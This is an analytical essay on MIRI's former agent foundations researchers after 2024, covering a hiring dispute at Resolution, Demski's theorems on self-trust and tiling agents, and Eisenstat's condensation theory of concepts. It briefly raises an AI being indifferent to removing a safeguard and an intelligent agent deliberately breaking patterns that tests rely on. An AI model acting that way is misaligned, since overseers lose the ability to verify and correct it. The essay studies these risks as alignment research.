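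Some commenters agreed that people doing original work need room for uncomfortable ideas. One thought the thread Irving had cited was quite tame, and another replied that Ngo had recently shared much more provocative posts. The best counterargument distinguished hiring Ngo from talking to him. If an organisation hired him, other good researchers might stay away because of his politics, and might have sound reasons to. The organisation could then admire his research, expect him to treat colleagues well and still reasonably decide that hiring him would do it more harm than good. The commenter who raised this possibility did not think all of it was likely to be true.

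Another commenter argued that Resolution might instead get a wider range of views by being more careful about whom it hires, if it wants academics from outside the online communities that many alignment researchers come from. Ideas like Ngo's have circulated in those communities for years.

The episode is weak evidence about how Resolution treats unusual research, since nobody there seems to have objected to Ngo's ideas about agency. Resolution also soon accepted a fair amount of open disagreement about its central purpose when it took on Gillen's team, who ranked delay above technical safety work in their announcement and declined to endorse the rest of the organisation. The episode is better evidence about how Resolution will act when a researcher might embarrass it. A theorist who is free to disagree about AI may still feel less free to write about politics.

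Ngo's broader fear doesn't depend on whether Resolution was right about him. Three of the five former MIRI theorists who still work mainly on agent foundations are now at Resolution. If its leaders misjudge which ideas are promising, their mistake will affect more of the field than one grantmaker's mistake did in 2025. For now, researchers have other places to go. Kosoy's group has its own donors, and Ngo mentored at AFFINE's seminar.

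Resolution's base grant includes a small budget for research by other groups, and Resolution has promised to recommend smaller organisations to donors. This could sustain research that Resolution would not hire someone to do. It could also make those groups depend on Resolution's opinion of them, much as independent theorists have depended on the few people who advise the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

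## Whether the direction changed: research on self-trust

One of the projects Resolution's agent foundations team announced in 2026 is about trust and legitimacy. It grew out of a question MIRI published in 2013, which was how an AI can trust the next version of itself. Abram Demski was writing about this question two years before he joined MIRI's staff. By December 2023, six months before MIRI ended its agent foundations team, he had widened it to trust between any two intelligent agents. Since leaving MIRI he has proved new theorems, but they cover only an agent that trusts itself.

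### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) modelled agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals. The pattern repeats like tiles on a floor, so researchers say a property "tiles" if an agent preserves it in its successors and when it modifies itself.

Take an agent that acts only when it has proved, in some fixed system of logic *T*, that the action is safe. It would like to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule. The successor will take an action *b* only if *T* proves "*b* is safe". So the agent needs to prove, for every *b* the successor might choose,

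□(*b* is safe) → (*b* is safe)

where □ again means "it is provable that". This looks harmless, because the agent already relies on such proofs whenever it acts. The obstacle is Löb's theorem, □(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*, which also leads the program in *Embedded Agency* to take the smaller bill. Here it means that *T* can vouch for its own proofs of *P* only if it proves *P* itself. To see what goes wrong, let *P* be "driving off this cliff is safe", and suppose that *T* does prove □*P* → *P*.

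1. Any system that can handle ordinary arithmetic can express a sentence *L* that amounts to "if *L* is provable, then *P*".
2. Suppose there is a proof of *L*. Then *T* can check it, and so proves that *L* is provable. Together with *L* itself, that gives *P*. A proof of *L* would therefore lead to a proof of *P*, and *T* can establish this much: □*L* → □*P*.
3. By assumption, *T* also proves □*P* → *P*. Joining the two gives □*L* → *P*.
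4. But □*L* → *P* is what *L* amounts to, so *T* has now proved *L*.
5. Since *T* has proved *L*, it also proves □*L*, and step 3 then gives *P*.

*T* has "proved" that the cliff is safe without using any facts about the cliff. The same steps work for any other sentence, so a system that could prove that whatever it proves is true would prove every sentence, true or false.

The agent could still approve a successor by checking each of its future actions separately, but it would then have to foresee everything the successor will do, which would leave little point in building a cleverer one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore wanted the agent to be able to trust a successor without predicting its choices. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

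One way around Löb's theorem is for each agent to trust only a system weaker than its own. Let level 0 be ordinary arithmetic, and let each higher level add the assumption that whatever the level below proves is true. An agent at level 3 can approve a successor that acts on level 2 proofs. That successor can approve one at level 1, which can approve one at level 0. The chain ends there, after three handovers, because there is no lower level. Starting at a higher level only delays the end, so an AI that began at level 1,000,000 and rewrote itself once a second would run out of levels in less than twelve days. Each version would also be able to prove less than the one before it.

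### From proofs to probabilities

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in April 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents tile. The reflective oracles of 2015 let probabilistic agents form hypotheses about themselves, but Demski likens them to prophecy. An agent with such an oracle can foresee its successor's actions, so it never has to trust something it can't predict.

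Logical induction, from 2016, came closer. A logical inductor learns to defer to its own later probabilities. In rough terms, and only in the long run,

Pr_now(*X* | Pr_later(*X*) > 0.9) ≳ 0.9

so if it will later give *X* more than 90%, that is a reason to give *X* at least about 90% now. It doesn't have to know in advance what it will conclude. It also doesn't have to assume that its later self is always right, which is the assumption that caused the trouble with proofs.

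However, this is trust in later beliefs, and tiling requires trust in later actions. A gambler can be sure he will know the odds better tomorrow and still lock up his money tonight because he doesn't trust himself with it. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Tiling Agents*, lists a June 2018 post titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". According to *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, November 2024), Sam Eisenstat did obtain a limited tiling result for a decision theory that uses logical induction, and Demski hoped to improve on it considerably.

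### Endorsing someone else

The question became broader while Demski was still at MIRI. Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, defined what it is for one agent to "endorse" another, a term he took from Scott Garrabrant. Alice endorses Bob's belief about *X* if she would adopt it on learning what it was:

Pr_Alice(*X* | "Pr_Bob(*X*) = *p*") = *p*

Suppose Alice and Bob both give a coin a 50% chance of heads, and then Bob looks at it. If Alice would move to 99% on hearing that Bob is now at 99%, she endorses his belief. She only has to think Bob is better informed than she is, not that he is infallible. A logical inductor's trust in itself is roughly the case where Bob is Alice at a later time. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had earlier proposed that people should always trust their future beliefs in this way. Demski disagreed that they always should, since someone who plans to get drunk shouldn't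 trust the beliefs they will have while drunk.

Choices need a separate definition. If Bob has to pick one of three doors, an average answer of 2 might mean he favours the second door or has no idea. So Demski defined endorsement of a choice relative to a goal. Alice endorses Bob's choice as serving a goal if she would make the same choice if she had that goal. By this test, she can recognise a chess opponent as good at winning while hoping he loses. Demski called the endorsement "absolute" when the goal is Alice's own. He speculated that an AI that endorsed people absolutely would let them rewrite its code. That would be a route to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

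Demski used "legitimacy" for what deserves endorsement, as opposed to what an agent happens to endorse. Correct mathematical proofs and well-conducted science are legitimate ways to change someone's mind, and addictive drugs usually are not. People can be wrong about what they endorse now, as when a child hates being made to do maths homework but later comes to love the subject. Even so, Demski thought it would be bad behaviour to build a superintelligent AI that selectively overrode people's endorsement based on its builder's theory of legitimacy.

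*Meaning & Agency* contains no theorem, and readers soon found gaps in its definitions. One asked whether Alice could recognise Bob as an agent if she played better chess than he did, since she would never copy his moves. Another raised the same problem with children, who are plainly agents although adults do most things better. Demski replied that children surprise adults often enough to count. He also suggested judging weaker agents from a more limited point of view, with less time or information than Alice has. That may work, but then whether something counts as an agent depends on which limits one picks.

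A third reader found a flaw in Demski's method for ranking advisers. Demski had proposed that Alice trusts Carol more than Bob if she would still follow Carol after hearing Bob's advice, but would not still follow Bob after hearing Carol's. He expected, without checking, that the rankings would be transitive, so that if Carol ranks above Bob and Bob above Dave, Carol ranks above Dave. In the reader's counterexample, Bob reports a coin toss wrongly a quarter of the time, Carol reports it wrongly one time in a hundred, and Dave reveals only whether Carol is wrong. Alice ranks Carol above Bob, and Bob above Dave, because Dave's report by itself gives her no information about the coin. But she doesn't rank Carol above Dave, because when Dave reports that Carol is wrong, she does the opposite of what Carol advises. Demski accepted the counterexample. It is a problem for tiling, which depends on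 long chains of trust, if those chains are built from comparisons between neighbours.

### What *Understanding Trust* proves

Nine months after leaving MIRI, Demski published theorems in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). Under the paper's definition, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The definition is relative to a list of possible modifications. An agent tiles if its earlier selves trust its later selves in this sense.

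They study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A problem about a coin shows why. A being who predicts people perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks for $10. On tails, it pays $100, but only to someone who would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being the kind of person who pays is worth

0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45

on average. After the coin lands heads, paying simply loses $10, and the two most popular decision theories advise against it. If an agent that follows either of them could rewrite itself before the toss, it would turn itself into one that pays. Its way of deciding therefore doesn't tile. An updateless agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays and has no need to rewrite itself.

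In the later version of Dai's theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, with a response for every situation it might meet. A tiling theorem for this version can be proved in a few lines. If the world responds only to what an agent does, not how it thinks, then for any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues found the theorem unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one big calculation that no realistic AI could carry out, and because this leaves no later decision for the earlier self to trust.

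Dai's original version chooses one action at a time, which can lead the agent to a worse outcome. Suppose an agent presses a green or a red button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it assigns probability *q* to its other press being green, the expected value in dollars is 10*q* for pressing green and 5(1 − *q*) for pressing red. Red looks better whenever *q* is below one third, so an agent that expects itself to press red will press red. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself, and any theorem has to exclude these cases by assumption.

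The main theorem does that, and has the agent reason about its own future choices. Imagine a robot that can rewire itself this morning so that it is certain to take the left-hand road this afternoon. The argument runs roughly as follows:

value of rewiring  
= value of pretending to rewire, then taking the left-hand road  
≤ value of the best act this morning without rewiring, then the best road  
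≤ value of the best act this morning without rewiring, then whatever road the robot's decision rule picks  
= value of the best act this morning without rewiring

The robot has nothing to gain from rewiring. The first line assumes that nobody rewards or punishes the rewiring as such. The last line holds because the robot is already certain that it will use its decision rule in the afternoon, so being told this changes nothing. It trusts its later self on general grounds, without needing to know which road the rule will pick, as the Vingean principle requires. Demski and colleagues knew of no earlier published tiling theorem for updateless decision theory.

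The weak point is the step from "the best road" to "whatever road the robot's decision rule picks". This step requires the robot to expect its rule's choice to be worth at least as much as the best road, before it knows which road that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be without knowing the move, and admit that it comes close to breaking the Vingean principle. Their robot can also change only one future response at a time, and cannot force itself to make further changes.

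The conclusion is also modest. The agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but this leaves open what it does when it is indifferent, and it might be indifferent to removing a safeguard that doesn't affect its goal. The theorem also holds for an agent with a terrible goal, so it can't show that an AI is safe, though it might help show that a safe AI would stay safe.

An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, loosens the chess-move assumption. If the agent's estimate of its future choice is too low by at most some amount ε, the advantage it sees in self-modification is also at most ε. For an agent that keeps learning, the average error can shrink to zero, but this requires either further assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations relate to one another or an agent that keeps exploring. If the proofs are right, the theorem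 is more robust than Demski and colleagues could show, though it needs some other assumptions.

### What logical induction still lacks

Demski and colleagues want to make the theorem realistic by replacing the robot, whose beliefs about itself are unrealistically good, with a logical inductor. One of the two difficulties is that an updateless agent keeps the commitments its earliest self would have made. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to compute, so acting on them would be absurd.

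They hope to solve this by having the agent use what it has learned unless there is a good reason not to. Suppose the coin in the coin problem is biased and the agent first watches some practice tosses. If the being asks only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them and pay whenever the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the being averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and always pay. Nobody has yet found a way to get the same behaviour when the new information comes from thinking rather than from watching coins.

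The other difficulty is that a logical inductor has probabilities for only a finite list of sentences at any moment, and a sentence describing all those probabilities would be longer than anything on the list. The agent therefore has no opinion about its own state of mind, which it needs to take into account when planning. Eisenstat's Bayesian version of logical induction extends its beliefs to such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this, together with a few further rules for keeping beliefs consistent, will be enough to prove theorems they describe as more realistic, "if still woefully unrealistic".

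### Is it the right problem?

A reader of *Seeking Collaborators* doubted that self-modification deserved so much attention. The reader thought it might be easier to prove good things about an AI whose learning algorithm stays fixed while the knowledge it learns becomes very powerful. Demski answered that he had lost interest in approaches built around Löb's theorem, because probabilistic results could be strong enough and needed tricks that looked less suspicious. He also preferred proving that a whole system had some safety property to proving each action safe.

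A later reply, probably also his, argued that even with a fixed algorithm, nobody would know how to rule out that learning had produced inner agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. Studying where the learning ends up would not help, because interesting systems take too long to get there. The reply shows that a fixed algorithm doesn't remove the problem, but a theorem about updateless agents doesn't provide a way to find an inner agent either.

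Another reader suggested starting with a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly, damaging it slightly and seeing whether it could repair itself. This would at least give researchers something to run. But noughts and crosses is so small that the damaged program could check every move of the repaired one, and the hard part of tiling is trusting a successor that one can't check.

Some work on proofs has continued. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) reported that a basic form of tiling seems to work if the agent proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of trying to prove safety directly. Payor credited the idea to a post from 13 years earlier. Demski thinks Löb-style reasoning may still matter for cooperation between agents, though he hopes to use a different result, Payor's Lemma, there.

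Demski himself raised the most damaging objection, that tiling results had a long way to go before they offered any advice that was not already obvious. He suggested that this was partly why so few people worked on them. His defence, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*, is that any safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe. Tests are a poor basis for such an argument because an intelligent agent can break an otherwise reliable pattern, sometimes on purpose. This is a strong reason for somebody to study trust, but a weaker reason to expect an answer in time. Demski has also tried to guess what practical advice a finished theory would give, so that engineers could test that advice sooner.

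### From self-trust to legitimacy

By November 2024 Demski was listing four uses for tiling: helping an AI preserve its own safety properties, helping people tell when they can justifiably trust an AI, getting the AI to trust people enough not to interfere with their decisions, including a decision to shut it down, and weeding out bad theories of rationality. The last use rests on the idea that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it advises its followers to abandon it. At least one other researcher adopted this framing. The essay *We are confused about agency* describes communication with an AI as a matter of people's trust in it, and corrigibility as a matter of its trust in people, and credits Demski with the general category.

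The definition of trust in *Understanding Trust* covers all of these cases, but its theorems apply only to a single agent. The robot can rely on its afternoon self because both share a goal, a set of starting beliefs and a decision rule. A person and an AI may share none of these, and the person isn't certain of the AI's decision rule. Demski anticipated this problem in *Seeking Collaborators*, where he wrote that researchers might completely solve tiling for logical inductors and still learn little about when people can trust an AI.

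He proposed to close the gap in stages. The theory would first have to allow for an AI that serves people who are unsure what they value. It would then need to handle several people whose values conflict, and after that people and machines that divide the world into different concepts. The last stage would cover several powerful AIs with different values that need to cooperate instead of fighting. He said his ideas about the later stages were murky.

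An AI that does only what people endorse could still talk them into trusting it if it can influence what they endorse, and a standard based on endorsement alone would not count that against it. A theory of trust between people and machines therefore needs some account of which changes of mind are legitimate, a problem that *Meaning & Agency* had identified but not solved. Gillen describes the trust and legitimacy project at Resolution as related to both *Meaning & Agency* and *Understanding Trust*, so the project continues an idea Demski published as a MIRI employee.

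### Before and after June 2024

The methods changed little when Demski left. Armstrong's remark about probabilities, Dai's decision theory and logical induction were all at least eight years old when *Understanding Trust* came out. The paper's main theorem uses an approach from work by Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen as interns at MIRI. Its ideas about updateless agents with limited computing power came partly from Demski's research with Martín Soto in the summer of 2023. The theorems were new, but MIRI's researchers had wanted results of this kind since 2013.

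The audience for the work changed more. MIRI's 2018 review had mentioned a Bayesian version of logical induction that nobody had written up. An appendix to *Understanding Trust* sets out Eisenstat's construction, which is probably the same idea or a later version of it. In January 2025 Demski started a public lecture series on tiling agents. He also began to describe a different way for the research to matter, through safety criteria that many researchers could agree on and that AI companies might adopt, perhaps because regulators required it.

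Leaving MIRI probably sped up this shift toward openness, given his backlog of unpublished results, but it can't explain the whole shift, because *Meaning & Agency* was public from the start. In early 2026 he was still sorting through ideas for his next tiling theorem.

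## Whether the direction changed: research on concepts

Demski's plan for a theory of trust eventually has to cover people and machines that divide the world into different concepts. His colleagues Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat have worked on that problem more directly, by studying which variables an agent should use to describe the world and when two agents will end up with the same ones. Garrabrant's theory came out at MIRI in 2021, and Eisenstat's followed about a year after MIRI ended the team. The mathematics in Eisenstat's theory is new, but the question behind it goes back to MIRI's first research agenda.

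### Two coins and whether they differ

Suppose someone tosses two coins. One can describe the four possible outcomes by the first coin, the second coin, or whether the two coins differ, which logicians call their exclusive-or.

In Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets, a factor is a way of sorting the outcomes into groups. Several factors together factorise the set if picking one group from each always leaves exactly one outcome. The two coins do this, since "first coin heads" and "second coin tails" leave a single possibility. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value:

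history(first coin) = {first coin}  
history(second coin) = {second coin}  
history(differ) = {first coin, second coin}

Garrabrant calls two variables orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, so the two coins are orthogonal. A variable X comes no later than a variable Y if Y's history contains all of X's. The history of whether the coins differ contains the histories of both coins, so each coin comes before it. This order is based on what determines what and need not match the order in clock time.

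Garrabrant proved that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. Independence in one distribution is not enough. If two coins are both fair, the first gives no information about whether they differ, even though it helps to determine it. This independence disappears if the second coin lands heads 80% of the time, because the coins then differ with probability 20% when the first shows heads and 80% when it shows tails.

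This is how the theory can recover an order in time from probabilities alone. Let the first coin land heads 60% of the time and the second 80%, and suppose a researcher records only the first coin and whether the two differ:

| | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| First coin heads | 48% | 12% |
| First coin tails | 8% | 32% |

The two recorded variables are correlated, but a researcher using Judea Pearl's standard method can't determine from that correlation which came first. Garrabrant's method also uses variables that the researcher could define from the recorded ones. One of these is true when the table reads "heads, same" or "tails, different". This variable is the unrecorded second coin, so it is true 80% of the time whatever the first coin shows. If that independence is not a coincidence, the second coin's history shares no factors with the first coin's. But anyone who knows the second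 coin and whether the coins differ can work out the first coin. So every factor in the first coin's history must also be in the history of "differ", which means the first coin came no later than "differ".

With two fair coins, each cell would be 25% and every pair of variables would be independent, so the researcher could not tell which two were the real factors.

### More than one level of detail

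In December 2024, Garrabrant and colleagues turned this into a general alternative to causal graphs, the diagrams of variables and arrows that Pearl's method uses. Causal graphs work well when researchers know the relevant variables and all are at the same level of detail. They are harder to apply to a photograph of a cup, because the cup's position is a function of the pixels. In a factored space, the position and the pixels are two ways of sorting the same outcomes, so researchers don't have to treat either as a cause of the other.

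The main theorem carries over the result about orthogonality, now called "structural independence". It also generalises a classical theorem about d-separation, the rule for determining from a causal graph which variables must be independent.

The theory allows many variables and gives little reason to prefer one to another. Ten outcomes can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways, and few of these would be useful concepts. Something else has to explain why people have a word for the cup but not for most other functions of the pixels.

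### Filing three bits

Eisenstat's *Condensation: A Theory of Concepts* (2025) offers an explanation that starts from given variables, which Demski suggests thinking of as questions someone may have to answer. It then posits latent variables, unobserved quantities that together contain the answers.

In his review, *Condensation*, Demski pictures the latent variables as notebooks behind an information desk, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk fetches, regardless of how much thinking that requires.

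Take three independent fair bits *A*, *B* and *C*, and two questions, *X*₁ = (*A*, *B*) and *X*₂ = (*A*, *C*). There are three obvious ways to file the bits:

| Filing | Bits stored | Bits read for *X*₁ | Bits read for *X*₂ | Bits read for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One file with everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A separate file for each question | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| *A*, *B* and *C* apart | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
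| Least possible | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Storing each bit separately, with *A* tagged for both questions, is the only one of these arrangements that is never wasteful. A separate file for each question works just as well for a visitor who asks only one, but it stores *A* twice. That duplication shows only when a visitor asks both questions, which is why Demski considers it crucial that visitors can ask several at once. One commenter on the review insisted that a separate file for each question is always perfect, but in this example it uses 4 bits where 3 would do.

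Eisenstat's definitions make this precise. Write *Y*_J for the latent variable with the set of tags *J*, and H for entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a variable. Each answer must be recoverable from the latents that have its tag. For a set of questions *Q*, the conditioned score is

score(*Q*) = sum of H(*Y*_J | latents with all the tags in *J* and more), over every *J* that overlaps *Q*

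The score conditions on the more general notebooks because the clerk always fetches those first. A notebook on fluid mechanics therefore needn't repeat what is in the one on differential equations. The score is never lower than the entropy of the answers. If it equals that entropy for every set of questions, the condensation is perfect, as it is when *A*, *B* and *C* are separate.

*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*, a post from a fellowship run by the research group Iliad, attributes any excess to one of two sources. A file may contain material that the answers don't reveal, as when the clerk fetches *C* for a visitor who asked only about *X*₁. Or files may overlap in ways that the more general files don't account for, as when two files both contain *A*.

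Ordinary data compression minimises only the total size, so it doesn't penalise storing everything in a single file. Condensation also makes it possible to answer a typical question from a small part of the stored information. Demski's follow-up, *Condensation and relevance*, calls this "local relevance".

*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives a larger example, with 36 points on a plane drawn from four clusters, which form two groups. One model predicts the points in order, each from all the earlier ones. It can predict very well, but the clerk has to fetch material on all 36 points to answer a question about the last one. A model with separate latents for the groups, the cluster centres, the common shape of the clusters and each point's own noise scores much better on most questions. So the description most people would give gets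 a better score, even when another model makes the same predictions.

### Why two good filing systems must agree

Suppose Alice keeps *A*, *B* and *C* separate, and Bob has another perfect condensation of the same two questions, with a shared file *T*. In a perfect condensation, one can work out any latent from any single answer it contributes to. So *T* is a function of *X*₁, which Alice rebuilds from *A* and *B*, and also of *X*₂, which she rebuilds from *A* and *C*. Since *B* and *C* are independent, *T* can depend only on *A*. The reverse argument shows that *A* depends only on *T*, so Bob's file must contain the same bit as *A*, though he may write it in another notation.

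The argument also works if everything is only roughly true. Let H(*U* | *V*) be the uncertainty about *U* that is left for someone who knows *V*, and let I(*U*; *V* | *W*) be the information *U* and *V* share beyond what *W* gives. Then

H(*T* | *A*) ≤ H(*T* | *X*₁) + H(*T* | *X*₂) + I(*B*; *C* | *A*)

If each answer leaves 0.05 bits of doubt about *T*, and *B* and *C* share 0.02 bits, then Alice's *A* leaves at most 0.12 bits of doubt about Bob's file.

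Bob's other files may differ from Alice's. For example, instead of *B*, he could store whether *A* and *B* differ, which takes the same space. That bit gives no information about *B* on its own, but combined with *A* it determines *B*. Eisenstat therefore treats a latent and all the more general latents above it as a single concept, and he compares these bundles. In two perfect condensations, corresponding bundles determine each other.

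Theorem 6.8, the objectivity theorem, extends this to imperfect condensations with any finite number of questions. It limits how uncertain someone can be about one person's latents if they know a chosen collection of the other's. The limit is again a sum of two kinds of error, the error in recovering a latent from the relevant answers and the latents' departure from the expected pattern of independence. When the scores are imperfect, information can leak between neighbouring concepts, so the collection may have to be slightly larger than the exact bundle.

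The inequality holds for both good and bad filing systems, but it is informative only when the errors are small. It also assumes that Alice and Bob have the same questions and assign the same probabilities to the answers. It does not guarantee that a good condensation exists, or that anyone could compute the translation between two of them in a reasonable time.

Sometimes no perfect condensation exists. For example, the three questions might be how each of two fair coins landed and whether the results differ. Any two of the answers are independent, so no shared file could be recoverable from each of them. With three separate files, a visitor who asks all three questions reads 3 bits when 2 would be enough. With a single 2-bit file, a visitor who asks about one coin reads one more bit than necessary. Demski traces this kind of failure to negative "interaction information", which here means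 that two unrelated facts become related once a third is known. Finite factored sets describe the same three variables without difficulty.

### When one observation is not enough

Perfect condensation also excludes the more ordinary case of a coin's bias, which is a natural concept for someone who watches the coin land many times but can't be worked out from a single toss. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, proposed a looser standard called almost perfect condensation. It requires that there not be too many latents, that they have roughly the right pattern of independence, and that each can be recovered approximately from any large enough part of the answers it contributes to.

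Eisenstat's example uses several dice, each with its own unknown bias. Every observation is the sum of rolls from two different dice. One sum gives little information about either die, but many sums involving the same die reveal its bias. If the latents' sets of tags also differ enough from one another, two almost perfect condensations should match one to one. If they don't, each of one person's latents should still follow from a small set of the other's. Eisenstat sketches the reasoning and leaves the full proofs for later.

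Eisenstat acknowledges that the dice example is artificial, and he thinks there are reasons to doubt that the colours in many natural scenes have an almost perfect condensation. Recovering the rough shape of a tree may require looking at the area around a particular branch, but keeping the concept of the tree separate from that of the branch means being able to do without that area. These requirements are compatible if the tree is much larger than the branch, but they can conflict when there is detail at every scale in between.

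A random walk, in which each step goes up or down at random, illustrates what might replace a one-to-one match between latents. One person might summarise the walk by its position halfway, then at the middle of each half, and so on, while another might divide it at different points. No latent in one scheme equals a latent in the other, but a few from one scheme give a good estimate of any in the other. It is an open question whether that would be enough for people to understand an AI's concepts, and the answer matters more for safety than the case where latents match exactly.

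Eisenstat had also asked how the new conditions relate to the original score. The Iliad post mostly answered this. Low scores imply the conditions on recovery and independence, but they don't limit the number of latents. The converse requires a stronger recovery condition.

### Wentworth's natural latents

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has worked for years on a similar theory outside MIRI. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents who make the same predictions but may use different latent variables, and gives conditions under which one agent's latents must translate into the other's. A latent is natural if the observed variables are independent of one another once the latent is known, and if any one of them is enough to recover it. In a weaker version, recovering the latent may require all but one of them.

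In the three-bit example, *A* is a natural latent of the two answers. Gillen and Chiang proved that natural latents and condensations are related in general. One can build a condensation with one shared file from any natural latent, and this at most doubles the error. Conversely, for any group of questions in a condensation, the latents that contribute to more than one of those questions together form a natural latent of the weaker kind. The theorem that two natural latents of the same variables determine each other is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

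So condensation is the more general theory. A natural latent is a single piece of shared information, while a condensation divides the shared information into several pieces and arranges them in a hierarchy. It also includes the information private to each answer, such as *B* and *C*. However, the agreement is weaker, because a piece only has to match when combined with the more general pieces above it.

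Demski also reports a philosophical difference. Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is one right way to carve up the world. He would rather explain what different agents have in common without assuming that. But as Demski points out, Eisenstat's theorem gives conditions under which there is one right set of latents, apart from notation. The difference most likely lies in the choice of questions, since agents who care about different questions can condense the same world differently, and the theorem does not require them to agree.

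### Doubts, and a first test

Demski was excited by condensation but listed several weaknesses. Like many theories of rationality, it ignores how much computation is needed. It also assumes that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag, which seemed artificial to him and hard to justify except by its results. If the clerk could choose which notebooks to fetch, one could compress the answer to every possible question, including joint questions, and fetch only the answer needed. The shared concepts would then disappear unless the theory penalized storage as well as fetching.

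A version for computer files, where the notebooks are strings of 0s and 1s, has a further problem. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, a set of notes by Gillen, considers a random string in which 70% of the bits are 1s. Ideally, a general file would record the 70%, and a small file would record each bit. Each bit carries about 0.88 bits of information, so a thousand of them could compress to about 881 bits. But no file can be shorter than one bit, so a thousand small files take 1,000 bits and the general file saves nothing. Gillen credits Eisenstat with a possible fix, in which the general file assigns probabilities to the contents of the other files and the score uses those probabilities instead of file lengths.

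A commenter on Demski's review raised the broadest doubt, about mathematical theories of alignment as a whole. The commenter thought such theories tend to be too general to make progress with, prove theorems only under questionable assumptions, and leave out something vital such as computational cost. Condensation does leave out computational cost, and its assumptions may fail for natural scenes. The complaint about progress applies less well, because within a year other people had connected the theory to natural latents, related its two sets of conditions to each other, and tried its score on a real neural network.

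Kirchner (2026) ran that trial in *Elementary condensation*. Eisenstat's paper describes a good condensation but gives no method for finding one, so Kirchner took candidate concepts from inside small language models and scored them. The concepts came from sparse autoencoders, which look for features that are rarely active, and from principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which the data vary most. Kirchner used random directions as a control. He turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable and tagged it with the word positions it correlated with.

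On artificial data with known concepts, the sparse autoencoder beat principal components and got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also beat them on the openings of children's stories, by a smaller margin. But principal components scored higher on a task where the model had to remember which of 50 words had come first. There, each of the sparse autoencoder's four features picked out a single word, present about 2% of the time, and four such features carry at most 0.6 bits. Principal components split the list into coarse groups of about 20%, and four of those can carry up to 2.9 bits. The higher score went to whichever method suited the data, which is a good sign that the score measures something real.

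Kirchner had not tested the objectivity theorem itself. Testing it would mean training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether, if both score well, they find the same concepts with the same tags. Until somebody does this, the only evidence that condensation explains agreement between real networks is mathematical.

### How much of this MIRI can claim

The work on finite factored sets dates entirely from the MIRI years, and the main theorem about factored space models probably does too. The title page of the December 2024 paper lists MIRI as the affiliation of both Garrabrant and Eisenstat. Garrabrant used a personal email address there instead of the MIRI address he had used on the 2021 paper. Eisenstat still used a MIRI address, which fits the other signs that he stayed affiliated with MIRI.

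Condensation is harder to date. Eisenstat cites the paper as part of the ODYSSEY conference, held in Berkeley at the end of August 2025. Gietelink Oldenziel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, gave 25 June as the deadline for papers, so Eisenstat probably finished it about a year after the team ended. A forty-page theory may well have taken longer than a year, so some of the ideas could date from the team's time. But Demski left it out of his December 2024 funding request, which would be a little surprising if the theory had been well advanced in June 2024. Most likely, Eisenstat did the bulk of the work after the team ended.

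His acknowledgements also suggest that the programme now draws on people from outside the 2024 team. He thanks Kaarel Hänni and James Cook for some of its ideas, and Cook and Gillen for comments. Gillen used to work at MIRI, but on a different team.

The question was already in Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda, as a problem called ontology identification. An AI whose goal is to make diamonds, defined in terms of carbon atoms, might learn a better physics that has no atoms in it. It would then need a way to find the diamonds in its new picture of the world. Condensation is a partial answer, because if the old and new pictures both organise the same questions well, the new one must still contain the information that made up the old concept. Demski's plan for trust would also have led him to the subject wherever he worked.

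The methods did change. Condensation measures information, while finite factored sets trace what determines what, and the two-coin case shows that one theory can succeed where the other fails. Condensation is closer to Wentworth's work than to Garrabrant's, and the *Natural abstractions* page of Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, lists Eisenstat alongside Wentworth. Priorities changed too. Eisenstat moved on from logical uncertainty, and Demski came to place most of his hope in condensation.

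The question of concepts seems to be an old one that became central, and the end of the team probably had little to do with that. *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, a September talk (Eisenstat, 2026), starts from the observation that different neural networks learn representations that partly match one another and human concepts. MIRI's researchers had far less evidence of this in 2014. The evidence now gives them good reason to expect a theorem about shared concepts to be true of real minds, and it would have done so even if they had all stayed at MIRI.

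## Whether the work became less coherent

There is little sign that the research of MIRI's 2024 team diverged after its members lost their jobs. They already had separate agendas in June 2024, and since then Demski's research has moved closer to Eisenstat's. But most of the evidence comes from Demski's reading and reviews of his colleagues' work, and it can't show what would have happened if MIRI had kept the team.

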